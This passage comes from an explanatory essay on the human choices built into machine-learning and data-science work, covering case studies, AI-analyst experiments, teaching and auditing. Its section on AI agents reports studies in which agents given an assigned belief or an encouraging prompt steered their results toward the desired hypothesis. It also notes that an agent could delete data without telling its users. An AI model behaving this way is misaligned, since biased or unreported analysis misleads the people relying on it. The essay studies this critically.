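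Practitioners no longer have to make some of those choices, such as which measurements a network should use to distinguish a chair from a table. But people still decide what counts as one item, what counts as similar and which answers count as correct, often at a different stage of the work or in a different organisation. They also have new choices to make, such as which pre-trained model to use and how to word a prompt.

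### Dance moves and coffee cups

Engdahl's thesis, which includes the study of the daily-activities benchmark, also describes a leading academic AI laboratory in North America. Engdahl spent a month there, followed its papers, documentation and talks online for a year, and interviewed its researchers. Some of them try to build as little human knowledge into their models as possible, citing the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that models do better when they learn from large amounts of data. Hand-made choices would be more likely to disappear in a laboratory like this one than elsewhere.

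One group built a system that predicts how people will move next when they dance.

1. A program collects online videos of couples dancing.
2. Software estimates the dancers' three-dimensional poses from the flat images, using knowledge of how cameras move and how joints bend.
3. A network compresses the movements into a fixed vocabulary of short pieces, and gives each piece a number called a *token*.
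4. Another network, of the type used in language models, learns which token is most likely to follow a given sequence.
5. The system looks up the predicted piece of movement, adds it to the dance and draws the result for the researchers to inspect.

The system learned from another program's estimates of the dancers' poses because nobody had measured where their limbs were. One researcher called these estimates "pseudo ground truth". If that program regularly misplaces an arm hidden behind a partner, the error can enter both the training and the test data, as can happen when annotators mark newsletters as spam. Researchers watching the finished dance would notice an elbow bending backwards, but they would probably miss an arm that is in the wrong place but looks plausible.

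The unit of analysis is a piece of movement. Dancing is continuous, so somebody has to choose how long each piece is and how many different pieces the vocabulary can hold. The vocabulary also determines which movements count as the same. Suppose it has only three entries for a raised arm, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and each movement gets the token of the nearest entry. Arms at 25 and 65 degrees then count as identical, while arms at 20 and 25 degrees count as different. The real system compares long lists of numbers instead of one angle, but it has the same kind of boundaries. A larger vocabulary would reduce the differences within each token but leave fewer examples of each to learn from.

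In another project, the researchers wanted to let people type "find the red chair" and see the chair highlighted in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a room. They combined a network that reconstructs a scene from photographs with CLIP, a pre-trained model that turns pictures and text into vectors, so that a picture's vector lies close to those of words that describe it. CLIP tends to summarise a whole picture instead of picking out the objects in it, so a close-up of a coffee cup produced a different description from a wider shot of the table. Both descriptions could be right, and the researchers had to decide how much of the scene to treat as one item.

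The researchers used an older technique called *image pyramids*, which processes a picture at several levels of detail at once. Their system estimated distances within the scene and matched each region with the most relevant level. One researcher called this solution "brute force". The group had to work out the unit itself, but it took its similarity measure from CLIP. CLIP's developers had determined what makes a picture similar to a phrase when they chose the captioned pictures to train it on.

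Even colleagues could not always tell whether a person had chosen something or a model had learned it. At one meeting, a researcher showed an animation of a body moving in an S shape, and someone asked whether the shape came from the training data or the model had learned to generate it. The researcher replied, "It's actually something I wrote myself."

### Adapting somebody else's model

Other teams in the thesis began with YOLO, a pre-trained model that finds objects in images. Maria's laboratory in the United States wanted dashboard cameras to identify passing cars and estimate their carbon emissions. YOLO could find the cars, but emissions depend on the make and model. The team extended a public dataset from 152 classes of car to 4,900, partly by separating cars by year of release. The team also ignored anything more than 15 metres from the camera, a limit Engdahl describes as relatively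 arbitrary. Maria explained, "It's kind of use-case driven, right?" On a wide road, this limit could leave out cars in the far lanes.

A biologist, John, wanted to use YOLO to study a species of bird that was missing from its training data. His team labelled new images and retrained the model to recognise eggs, chicks and adults. These categories were enough for counting birds, but John had to follow individuals to find out how long parents left their chicks alone. He added software that read the numbers on the birds' leg rings. When the birds crowded together, the boxes meant to follow individuals sometimes shifted, which could mix up one bird's absences with another's.

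With YOLO, neither team had to design features, but both still had to choose categories and decide what to leave out. They could test the result by counting how many cars or birds the model got right. Kristin Branson, who applies machine learning to neuroscience, said at *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a panel discussion held by the US research institute Data & Society, that language models are harder to evaluate. They learn to predict the next word, which is rarely what people want from them, and they have so many uses that there is no agreed test.

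### Who decides what good advice is

A team at a private US university faced this problem when it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve weeks of fieldwork with the team from June to August 2025. One researcher joined the team's three developers, attended their daily meetings and read their messages. The developers worked with the university's teaching centre, whose consultants already gave lecturers this kind of advice in person.

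The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations, but learned that recording could discourage lecturers from taking part and damage their trust in the service. They then staged consultations with four participants, but these produced too little material, and the transcripts were full of short filler replies. Next they built a program that played a lecturer with a problem, and paid 18 experts to type replies to it. This produced more than 130 dialogues, although one expert could manage only two or three at a time because the problems became repetitive.

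The developers considered 130 dialogues too few to train a model, so they generated 1,000 artificial ones in the same style and trained the chatbot on those. They did not have time to evaluate the artificial dialogues directly. Even in the original dialogues, one of the speakers was an imitation. Like AutoServe's team, the developers repeatedly used what they could get in place of what they wanted.

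The developers also wrote the first version of the criteria for good advice, using guidance they found online. They thought it was too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to improve it. The experts clarified the wording and the scales. But they couldn't see how an edit changed the chatbot's scores, so they made mostly small changes and kept the developers' structure. Some also found it hard to remember that they were there to assess the criteria and not the chatbot.

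The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the work was tedious, and the developers took it over. They reasoned that after the workshops they knew roughly how an expert would apply the criteria. They also had a language model rate the answers, and adjusted its prompt until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers. This means they partly designed the automatic ratings to agree with the developers, whose own product was being rated. The technical lead complained that the scores could change when somebody added to the prompt.

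Finally, the developers used the scores to decide which criteria to keep. "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important," the technical lead said. Dropping such criteria makes sense for finding differences between two models, but it can make a small difference look large. Suppose two chatbots both score 10 on eight criteria, and on each of the other two criteria one chatbot scores 8 and the other scores 6. Their averages are 9.6 and 9.2. If the team drops the eight criteria on which they tie, the averages become 8 and 6. One of the eight might be whether the chatbot keeps a lecturer's problems confidential, and if the team no longer measures that, it won't notice when a later version fails to do so.

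The fieldwork ended before the chatbot was in use, so it cannot show whether these compromises made the advice worse. A company with a larger budget might have kept its experts involved longer.

### Agents with the same data

Researchers have recently repeated the many-analysts design with language models in place of human teams. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) and *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) mainly measured how much the results vary. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) also changed the part of the prompt about the hypothesis.

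| Study | Subject of the data | Models | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Alexander | Public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada | Six, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 480 |
| Gao and Xiao | Trading in a US share fund, 2015–2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 150 |
| Bertran and colleagues | Red cards in football; programmers' speed with AI help; television news and political views | Two Claude and two Qwen models | 4,946 |
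| Miao and colleagues | Immigration and welfare; coffee and health; social media and teenagers' mental health; gut bacteria and weight | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 160, each trying 100 analyses |

Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompt style and settings ten times. The models had to find people who had been appointed to the same position more than once, then test whether departments that made more appointments also had a higher rate of reappointment. Some estimates were positive and others negative, even among runs with identical instructions. Much of the variation came from data preparation choices that the prompt had left open. For example, when records tied, the code's sort order determined which one counted as the first appointment. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few found one. The models wrote their code without seeing the results.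 An agent that could inspect its output might correct some mistakes, but the prompt would still not tell it how to handle ties.

In Gao and Xiao's study, AI agents had to say whether trading volume had risen or fallen, and the answer depended on the unit they chose. Those that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be true when prices rise. If people trade 100 shares at $200 one year and 80 shares at $300 in a later year, the number of shares traded falls by 20% while their value rises from $20,000 to $24,000.

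Models also consistently favoured particular methods. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents that ran on OpenAI's models. A company that runs one supplier's model a hundred times could therefore mistake a result that depends on the model's usual method for a reliable finding. Human teams that studied similar questions disagreed over the same sorts of choice but used a wider range of methods. Of these teams, 58% measured change in a way that none of the 150 Claude agents tried, perhaps partly because of how the agents' instructions were worded.

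Gao and Xiao then had agents review each other's work, which left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports had a much larger effect. On a question about market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used a measure called autocorrelation switched to the measure in those reports. Within the kinds of measure that agents converged on, the spread of results fell by 80–99%. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence largely to imitation, so agreement between agents that have read each other's work is poor evidence that they are right.

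### What the prompt can change

Bertran and colleagues used five prompts, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged the agent to search for a supporting result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two prompts by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 for the programming data. An AI auditor rejected 21% of runs under the most sceptical prompt and 57% under the most encouraging one. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

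A stated belief had a larger effect in the study by Miao and colleagues. They told each agent that it held one of two opposing views, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. The agents' estimates tended to match their assigned views. For immigration, the estimates of opposing agents differed on average by two percentage points of support for each point of immigration. Opposing agents still disagreed, though less, after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes.

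The gap was almost zero in the first of ten rounds of analysis and grew over the later rounds. It widened further when each agent chose one of its 100 analyses to report. An agent that has to try 100 analyses has more opportunities to follow its assigned view, which may explain why belief mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues, though neither study tested this.

Miao and colleagues also report that the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. That comparison is shaky because the human gap appears to be the one Borjas and Breznau reported, which was no longer significant after a coding error was corrected. The differences between the agents do not depend on this comparison.

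### Choices in the log and in the report

Agents can leave a much fuller record than people do. Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap grew because their agents logged every analysis, including those they discarded. In the logs, two agents with opposing views got nearly the same negative result for immigration. One treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. A human analyst might make the same choice without recording it.

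Agents' reports are also somewhat more complete than human teams', according to Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*. They used language models to compare code with written reports for 204 of the football analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 by human teams. From the report alone, they could recover about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. The reports did not mention 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code at all, and presumably described the rest too vaguely to identify. The human figure comes only from teams that had published their code, who may have been more careful than the others.

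But a report can describe its analysis clearly and still leave out the search that led to it. Of the 160 reports in Miao and colleagues' study, 137 passed a review by another AI model. Human reviewers checked 40 reports, and a majority approved 31 of them. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, but not the other 99 analyses. Many of the analyses were defensible on their own, so the reviewers were not necessarily careless.

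Human researchers also leave important choices out of their papers. Gao and Xiao had agents reanalyse ten published papers and found that the papers mostly did not discuss the choices most likely to overturn their conclusions. But somebody on a human team made those choices and may be able to explain them, whereas a person who asks an agent for an answer may never learn that there was a choice. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri, another speaker on the Data & Society panel, worries that scientists who rely on AI will produce more but understand less. These studies of agents don't test that worry, because none observed how people use an agent's results or whether they read its logs.

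Users can tell an agent to stop and ask before it makes an important decision, but they or the agent must recognise which decisions are important. Max raised his doubts about AutoServe's high earners at a meeting, where Martin could stop him from changing the data. An agent could delete those applicants with one line of code and train the model without asking. The code would still be in the log, but Martin would need a reason to look for it.

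## Teaching people to make and notice these choices

Students who learn clustering on unlabelled dots, as the machine-learning class did, get good practice in the steps of the method but none in deciding whether it suits the data or what to put into it. As a result, they may not recognise an important decision when an AI agent makes one for them.

### Why teachers start with dots

Teachers have good reasons to leave the labels off at first. A student who has learned to merge the two closest clusters of dots can do the same with shops, patients or novels, while one who learned it only as a way to sort patients might not recognise the same problem in a bookshop. Dots also limit how much a beginner has to think about. If the lesson had used hospital records, the class would have had to deal with missing blood pressure readings before merging anything, and a student with a wrong answer would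 not have known whether the mistake came from the arithmetic or the data.

The digital humanities workshops lacked this preparation. Participants had to make decisions about which novels to include and how authors mark speech, but they spent part of the last session confusing quotation marks with the pieces of text between them. Clearing this up beforehand would have left more time for the harder questions.

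Abstract exercises are therefore a sensible way to begin, but students then need untidy data and a teacher who asks what else they could have done. Passi and Jackson also saw beginners' mistakes in the machine-learning class, such as testing a model on part of its training data, so starting with abstract exercises does not prevent them all.

Professionals pick up much of this knowledge informally. Passi and Jackson write that analysts share workarounds and "good enough" solutions in hallways and around the water cooler but leave them out of their publications. Hollinshead, in a December 2025 thesis that includes a study of the author's own data practices, similarly complains that data science training leaves out the skill and effort needed to generate data in real situations.

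### Watching people learn the work

For the thesis *AI at Work*, Saha (2025) learned the job by working alongside data scientists at a commercial AI company in Manchester and an academic laboratory in Liverpool. The thesis uses *ethnomethodology*, founded by Harold Garfinkel, which studies the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they are doing and show it to each other. This approach requires a researcher who can do the work as well as describe it, and Saha had experience in both computer science and sociology.

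Saha worked through tutorials as part of the fieldwork and notes that data scientists also use them in their professional practice. If professionals keep learning this way, a choice made without comment in a tutorial could end up in a working system. But the thesis aims to describe how data scientists work and does not compare ways of teaching them.

In 2019, fourteen professionals in the Netherlands, nearly all from mental healthcare organisations, took a four-month course in basic machine learning while working on projects for their employers, such as predicting relapses or the cost of treatment. An ethnographer attended the four training days. When the class discussed selecting and reshaping variables, one participant asked whether it was better to be strict or flexible. The teacher found it difficult to give general advice and called it a balance. The participant objected that entire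 studies are about such questions.

The teacher kept encouraging participants to consult people who knew the subject. Participants started chat groups with psychiatrists and set up advisory groups, and clinicians helped them settle definitions and cut-off points. Participants also learned that some familiar rules no longer applied. The teacher had learned in traditional statistics never to accept bias, a systematic error in an estimate, but now accepted a little if it made predictions vary less from one sample to another.

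Most of the projects were unfinished when the course ended. On the last day, one participant admitted to running scripts and getting results without knowing what was being compared, and found it frightening that somebody could get it so wrong. That worry may be a better outcome than confidence, because somebody who knows that a script can run without errors and still produce a result that doesn't address the question has a reason to ask a psychiatrist before using it. The fieldwork could not show whether the participants' later models were any better as a result.

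Courses also teach students what counts as a good result. Lowrie (2023), in *Ethnography of Data Science and Algorithmic Systems*, describes an earlier article, based on fieldwork with Moscow data scientists, as a study of what follows when "efficiency" replaces "truth" as the standard for judging work in big data. For example, a delivery company may care more about getting a good route within two seconds than about finding the shortest one. Efficiency is often a sensible standard, but students still have to ask what the algorithm is efficient at, because a program could fill vans efficiently by refusing parcels for remote villages.

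Industry helped shape this training. According to Allegra Lab's *Neoliberalism as Liberation in Russian Data Science*, a new computer science department in Moscow invited people from Yandex, a Russian internet company, to join its academic council, mainly to advise on the curriculum and make sure that students learned "only useful and modern techniques". A company that might hire the graduates therefore helped decide what was useful. The staff welcomed the company's involvement because they associated the old system with corruption and with professors who repeated their lectures from the 1990s.

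The same community was building measures to evaluate research and teaching, including its own. CASTAC's *Let's Think about the University* reports that the data scientists knew these measures were subjective and political, and discussed at length what good teaching was. They used the measures anyway because they considered them fairer than the patronage they were trying to replace.

### An ethnography of a dataset

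Some courses teach students to examine data in this way while they learn to analyse it. Poirier (2020), in *Ethnographies of Datasets*, describes an undergraduate course at the University of California, Davis, in which each student spends a term on one public dataset. Students summarise the data in the programming language R and keep field notes on where the data came from and what their own analysis leaves out. Poirier combines the two tasks because students who learn about ethics separately from data analysis may come to see it as a check to do before or after the real work.

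One student, Aishwarya Asthana, counted the recorded causes of California wildfires from 1878 to 2017. The state's fire department sorts the causes into 19 categories and attributes 184 fires to "Campfire" and four to "Illegal Alien Campfire". Poirier asks why the second category exists. The department's documentation does not explain it, but people have used such fires in campaigns against undocumented immigrants for more than two decades. Somebody who read only the counts might miss this and report that undocumented immigrants' campfires are the rarest cause of wildfires. The counts are also weak evidence about who starts fires, because the cause of another 6,367 fires is unknown.

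Students first describe the ideal dataset for their question, then look for it. They rarely find it, so they have to narrow the question, much as AutoServe's team did when dealers would not share their decisions. Poirier helps them choose a replacement dataset, which has to be messy enough to learn from but documented well enough to investigate.

The students then work through nine notebooks, documents that combine instructions, code and boxes for written reflections. In one early task, they count the rows in their dataset and the distinct values of whatever is supposed to identify each row. If the numbers differ, either the data contain duplicates or the student has misunderstood what a row stands for.

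- **How people collected the data.** A student who investigated a survey of North American birds found that volunteers drive along about 4,100 routes and count the birds they see or hear in three minutes at each stop. They start half an hour before sunrise and avoid fog, rain and wind, so that counts from different places are comparable.
- **What the entries mean.** A student of California crime records learned that police report only the most serious offence in an incident. If a burglar also steals a car, the records show a burglary, so they undercount car theft.
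- **How the categories divide the world.** Students plot how many records fall into each category and ask what does not fit. Many saw nothing to discuss in a division by US state, because states are "standard".
- **How place and time affect the records.** Students who examined calls to the police about domestic violence realised that a county may receive more calls because people there trust the police to help.

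In another task, Janelle Marie Salanga compared how much states spend on telling people about food assistance. Salanga used only the years 2009 to 2015, because a 2009 law had greatly expanded the programme, and took the median for each state. California had the highest median, and Poirier writes that several states spent nothing. But a median of zero over seven years shows only that a state spent nothing in at least four of them. Salanga next plotted how much each state's spending varied, which is a good way to guard against this kind of mistake.

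The task made some students uncomfortable. They tried to keep their own views out of their decisions, and worried that any choice they made would bias the analysis and invalidate it. Their worry was partly justified, because picking years to get a desired answer would invalidate the analysis. But Salanga chose the years for a reason that did not depend on the result, and a reader could disagree with the choice and try other years.

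Poirier reports that the notebooks helped people who had never programmed, and that the examples in them seemed to produce more thoughtful reflections. But advanced students followed the templates closely and explored less. Most students rarely looked beyond the official documentation, so they missed what journalists, activists and other researchers had said about the data. Poirier also sees a risk in showing students how messy public data are when many people in the United States distrust evidence. Having students estimate how much an error changes the answer could reduce this risk, since a flawed count can still be good enough for some purposes.

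Some social scientists want data science courses to also teach interpretive methods, which are used to study what an action means to the people involved, and *reflexivity*, which means examining how one's own assumptions affect the research. Two studies of Wikipedia show what interpretation can add. The first counted a conflict whenever one automated program, or bot, undid another's edit, and found a great deal of conflict. In the second, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, who knew the site well, examined what the bots were doing and concluded that only about 1% of these cases were conflicts. In a case that wasn't a conflict, one bot might label an article as having no links, and another might remove the label once somebody had added one. Students could learn the value of interpretation by reading 50 randomly chosen cases before deciding what to count.

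### An exercise with six customers

An instructor with one class to spare could ask pairs of students to cluster the same small table. This invented example shows what six customers buy from a bakery each month. A loaf costs $4 and a cake costs $20.

| Customer | Loaves | Cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Cal | 12 | 1 |
| Dot | 14 | 4 |
| Eve | 4 | 0 |
| Fay | 11 | 5 |

1. Each pair chooses how to scale the two columns, how to measure similarity and how many groups to make. Before calculating anything, they write down a reason for each choice and an alternative they rejected.
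2. They merge the customers into groups using complete linkage, the farthest-members rule.
3. They compare results with a pair who got different groups. The two pairs change one choice at a time until their groups match, so that they can see which choices made the difference.
4. The instructor tells the class what the owner wants the groups for, and each pair decides whether to keep its answer.

The instructor sets the linkage rule so that the pairs have fewer differences to trace, but could let them vary it in a second round. These are some of the results the pairs might get.

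| What the pair compares | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of loaves and cakes | Ana, Ben, Eve; Cal, Dot, Fay | Ana, Eve; Ben; Cal, Dot, Fay |
| Dollars spent on loaves and on cakes | Ana, Cal, Eve; Ben, Dot, Fay | Ana, Cal, Eve; Ben; Dot, Fay |
| Share of spending that goes on bread | Ana, Ben, Dot, Fay; Cal, Eve | Ana, Dot, Fay; Ben; Cal, Eve |

The first two rows use straight-line distance and differ only in scaling. A cake counts for as much as a loaf in the first and five times as much in the second. Standardising the columns gives the same groups as using dollars. The third row measures similarity differently, by the gap between two customers' shares.

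The last step matters because students may otherwise conclude that any answer will do. If the owner wants to advertise a new cake, the first row is a poor choice because it puts Ben, who buys four cakes a month, with Eve, who buys none. That row would be more useful for working out who will be affected when the bakery runs short of bread. The third row puts Dot, who spends $136 a month, in the same group as Ana, who spends $32. That is reasonable if the owner wants to know who prefers bread, but not if they want to know which customers the bakery most needs to keep.

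### What teachers report and what tests measure

There is little evidence that courses like these change what people do later. Poirier judged the Davis course by reading students' work, which can show that they noticed a choice when a notebook exercise prompted them, but not whether they would notice one without a prompt at work, under a deadline.

Students' own accounts have a different weakness, in that they may come from people who already noticed such choices before taking the course. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019) quotes a student who thinks that choosing the mean or the median to set an insurance rate "is an ethical decision". Suppose five drivers in a neighbourhood claim $0, $0, $100, $200 and $4,700 in a year. The mean is $1,000 and the median is $100. If the insurer bases the neighbourhood's rate on the mean, four drivers pay towards one driver's accident, but if it uses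 the median, it has to recover the shortfall from customers elsewhere. The student praised the course for providing structure and tools, but had been making this argument since early in their career.

An instructor could measure the effect of the bakery exercise by giving students an unlabelled table a few weeks later and counting how many ask what the rows and columns mean before they start. The instructor could then compare that count with the count from a class that had practised only on dots.

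Researchers have collected much more evidence on how AI help affects learning. In a trial described in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. The developers who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores, but they chose to work that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

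*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite. One study session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but the gain was still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations when they were excluded, depending on how the researchers identified the violations.

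This appears to be the trial that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes to Contractor and Reyes. According to that review, the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts, and those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In other trials the review describes, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's immediate results but harmed their later work without it. The harm was mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. How people use AI therefore probably matters more than whether they have it, although the researchers did not assign people to these ways of using it.

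None of these tests was designed to measure whether someone would question a target variable or a threshold. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which combines studies of programming, likewise measures learning by exam performance. A student could do well in such an exam and still delete every lead with a credit score near 500 without asking what this does to the test.

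Open-ended assignments require decisions more like those an analyst makes. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) found that students used AI mainly to write and debug code. They said they did not trust its suggestions without checking them, yet several submitted code or models they did not understand. Building a physical model involves decisions about what to leave out, such as air resistance, so students who submit a model they don't understand may not know what was left out.

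Teachers are trying several ways to keep students involved in these decisions. *A Framework for Teaching the Responsible and Effective Use of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that statistics students plan the work and check the results themselves, and consider whether they are allowed to upload the data. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026), a report on a visualisation course that experimented with AI-written code, asks how teachers can tell when students have bypassed the learning, and describes its evidence as "partly anecdotal".

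One approach is to test students on their own assignments. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a course that let students use AI on programming assignments and then gave them written quizzes. In a survey, 93% of students said the quizzes motivated them to read and understand the code before submitting it. This is encouraging, but students who say they understand their code may be wrong.

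In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system questioned each student about their own code for 16 minutes. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the code, so working code was little evidence that a student could explain it. The scores did distinguish between students whom the course's tests could not separate, and they matched how well students were doing across their degree. That match could reflect general ability or skill at exams as well as an understanding of the code. The researchers have yet to compare the system with human examiners.

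The same format could test judgement if the examiner also asked about decisions that are not obvious from the code. A student who can explain every line of a clustering program may still be unable to explain why each row represents a customer instead of a visit.

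## Recording and auditing the choices

Analysts find it easier to explain a choice if somebody wrote down the reason at the time. Early in their fieldwork at DeepNetwork, Passi and Jackson found that the company strongly emphasized documenting code, but its data scientists recorded much less about how they prepared data, selected models and engineered features. A data scientist might note in a code comment that a function removes rows in a certain score range, but not explain why.

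The researchers introduced detailed documentation of projects and decisions at the company, but they do not report how well it worked. They recommend that companies record data decisions, model choices and interim results, and set aside resources for doing so.

### What an auditor could find out

Suppose an auditor has Max's code for the loan model, his final dataset and the reported score of 76%. By running the code, the auditor can check the score and see that "accuracy" meant precision. Max also deleted the leads in the 476–525 range. If he did this in the main program, the auditor can read the line that removes them. If he did it beforehand, in a separate script or a spreadsheet, the auditor might notice that one supplier's ranges jump from 426–475 to 526–575, but could not tell whether Max had removed the leads in between or the supplier had never sent any.

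| What the auditor wants to know | Do the code, final dataset and score answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model score 76% on this data? | Yes | |
| Did the team delete any leads? | Only if the deletion is in the code | The original dataset |
| How many, and from which suppliers? | No | The original dataset |
| What else did Max try? | Probably not | Earlier versions of the code, or his notes |
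| Why did the team divide the scores at 500? | No | The business analysts' market analysis |
| How often is the model right about people near 500? | No | Exact scores, which AutoServe did not have |

According to Passi and Jackson, each of Max's earlier attempts lowered the model's score. An auditor who knew this would ask whether he deleted the leads because nobody could tell which side of 500 they were on, or because deleting them gave the best score. He may have had both reasons. The final code would probably contain only the version he kept.

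With the original dataset, the auditor could put limits on the error. Suppose the auditor adds the deleted leads back to the test data in their original proportion, runs the model, and finds that 30 of every 100 leads it flags are in the 476–525 range (the 30 is an invented figure). The model is correct on 76% of the other 70, or about 53 leads. Precision is then 53% if none of the 30 has a score above 500, and 83% if all of them do. The auditor still doesn't know the true figure, but can report that 76% might be up to 23 points too high or up to 7 points too low.

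### Two kinds of audit

Passi and Jackson distinguish two ways of holding this kind of work to account. In *algorithmic witnessing*, data scientists retrace the technical steps and try to reproduce the model and its results. The name recalls "virtual witnessing", the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's term for how early experimenters used standard methods and conventional reporting to convince readers who had not been present. In *deliberative accountability*, people with different expertise, such as business analysts, managers and data scientists, question the choices together and judge the system by more than one standard.

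Retracing the work is the better way to catch technical mistakes. It can reveal that some customers are in both the training and the test data, or that somebody calculated the score wrongly. But anyone who repeats Max's steps on Max's data will also repeat the deletion and get 76% again. Reproducing a result confirms that the team did what it reported, but doesn't show that its choices were justified.

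Questioning the choices can catch mistakes that don't show up in the calculation, as when Max's managers stopped him from altering the high earners' records. If he had gone ahead, a technical auditor would have found code that ran as he intended. Car dealers could also have helped by saying whether they treated an applicant with a score of 505 like one with a score of 590.

A group can also agree on something false, as DeltaTribe's analysts may have done when they approved the feature list, so people in such meetings need to see the results of a technical check. They need to understand each other too. Several people at DeepNetwork complained that the data scientists they dealt with lacked the "vocabulary" for working with business teams, and one senior member of a business team called data scientists "very eager to crunch numbers".

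Passi and Jackson's two terms come from watching everyday work, in which colleagues informally checked and challenged each other. The researchers did not test which kind of audit finds more errors. The distinction is still useful to anyone commissioning an audit, because a firm of technical experts may do the first kind thoroughly and never attempt the second.

### A record of the deletion

Both kinds of audit are easier if the team keeps *decision records*, short notes that describe a choice and the reasons for it. AutoServe's team could have written the following record. The entries in italics are invented because neither published account of the project includes that information.

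| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Delete every lead with a score range of 476–525 from the training and test data |
| Reason | The model predicts whether a score is above 500, and nobody knows which side of 500 these people are on |
| Alternatives tried | Several ways of separating these leads, all of which lowered the model's score. *Details and scores are in the project log* |
| Alternatives not tried | *Ask the suppliers for narrower ranges; treat these leads as a third category, "uncertain"* |
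| Cases affected | *12,000 of the 100,000 leads with a score range, all from two suppliers* |
| Effect on the score | Precision is 76% without these leads. *With them, it would be between 53% and 83%* |
| Effect in use | New leads arrive without a score, so the model will have to classify people in this range |
| Agreed by | *The data scientist and a business analyst, on 3 July. The director of data science has not seen it yet* |
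| Revisit | *Before any pilot with dealers, or when a supplier provides exact scores* |

An auditor can check the numbers in this record against the data if the team has kept the deleted leads in a separate file. The stated reason is harder to check, so the record also lists what the team tried and how each attempt scored. The business staff would probably have found the entry on use most helpful. They had struggled with Max's formulas, but they wouldn't have needed formulas to see the problem with testing a model on easy cases and then using it on hard ones.

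The record also lets people disagree with a decision while it can still be changed. Someone who reads "treat these leads as a third category" might point out that dealers can obtain exact scores, so they could check those applicants themselves. Without the record, that person would first have to find out that the leads were missing.

### How documentation works in practice

Few teams seem to keep records like this. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the European Union who work with machine learning under data-protection or AI rules. Ten had data or engineering roles, and four had legal and compliance roles in the audit industry. The researchers asked the participants about their own projects and gave them short invented scenarios, one of which was preparing for an audit.

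Many of the interviewees admitted that they would struggle to produce the full documentation. They could show accuracy checks or some tests for bias, but not a continuous account from the collection of the data to the finished model. One engineer could show only "what we tested last month". The interviewees' software recorded what had changed between two versions of a model but not why, so they often had to reconstruct the reason by hand when somebody asked why a model used a certain field. A data scientist at a bank called this "detective work we shouldn't have to do" and joked that retracing the full history of a dataset would mean chasing five teams and seven tools.

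Where documents existed, they often contradicted each other. Teams stored explanations in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis, and nothing kept these consistent as the data changed. People usually wrote the explanations after finishing the work. One engineer's team drew diagrams of its data sources only "when something goes wrong".

Responsibility was also unclear. One interviewee's team assumed that the legal department reviewed certain procedures, while "legal thought we were controlling it". Each side wanted the other to involve it earlier. AI assistants helped a little by summarising code, but they could not keep the documents up to date as the system changed.

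The researchers asked people about difficulties and the support they needed, so they probably heard less about records that worked well. They recruited mostly through professional networks and events, many of the interviewees worked for very large companies, and nobody checked the interviewees' accounts against internal documents. Still, the interviewees had some experience of compliance and little reason to make their own preparations sound worse than they were. Other organisations may well keep poorer records.

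Miceli and colleagues studied documentation from the perspective of the people who collect and label data. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), they spent two and a half years working with two companies in Bulgaria and Argentina, held 33 interviews and ran five workshops to design documentation with the workers. They argue for documenting how people produce data, instead of only describing the finished dataset. For example, if a client changed the definition of a complaint halfway through a labelling job, a record of production would show which labels came before the change, while a description of the finished dataset might give only the final definition.

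They also suggest that one document can serve several groups if each can use it in its own way while the central content stays the same. An annotator might look up an instruction in it, and a client might find out how the company resolved disagreements. Designing a form with the people who will fill it in seems sensible, but a study of two companies cannot show how many other companies would use the form.

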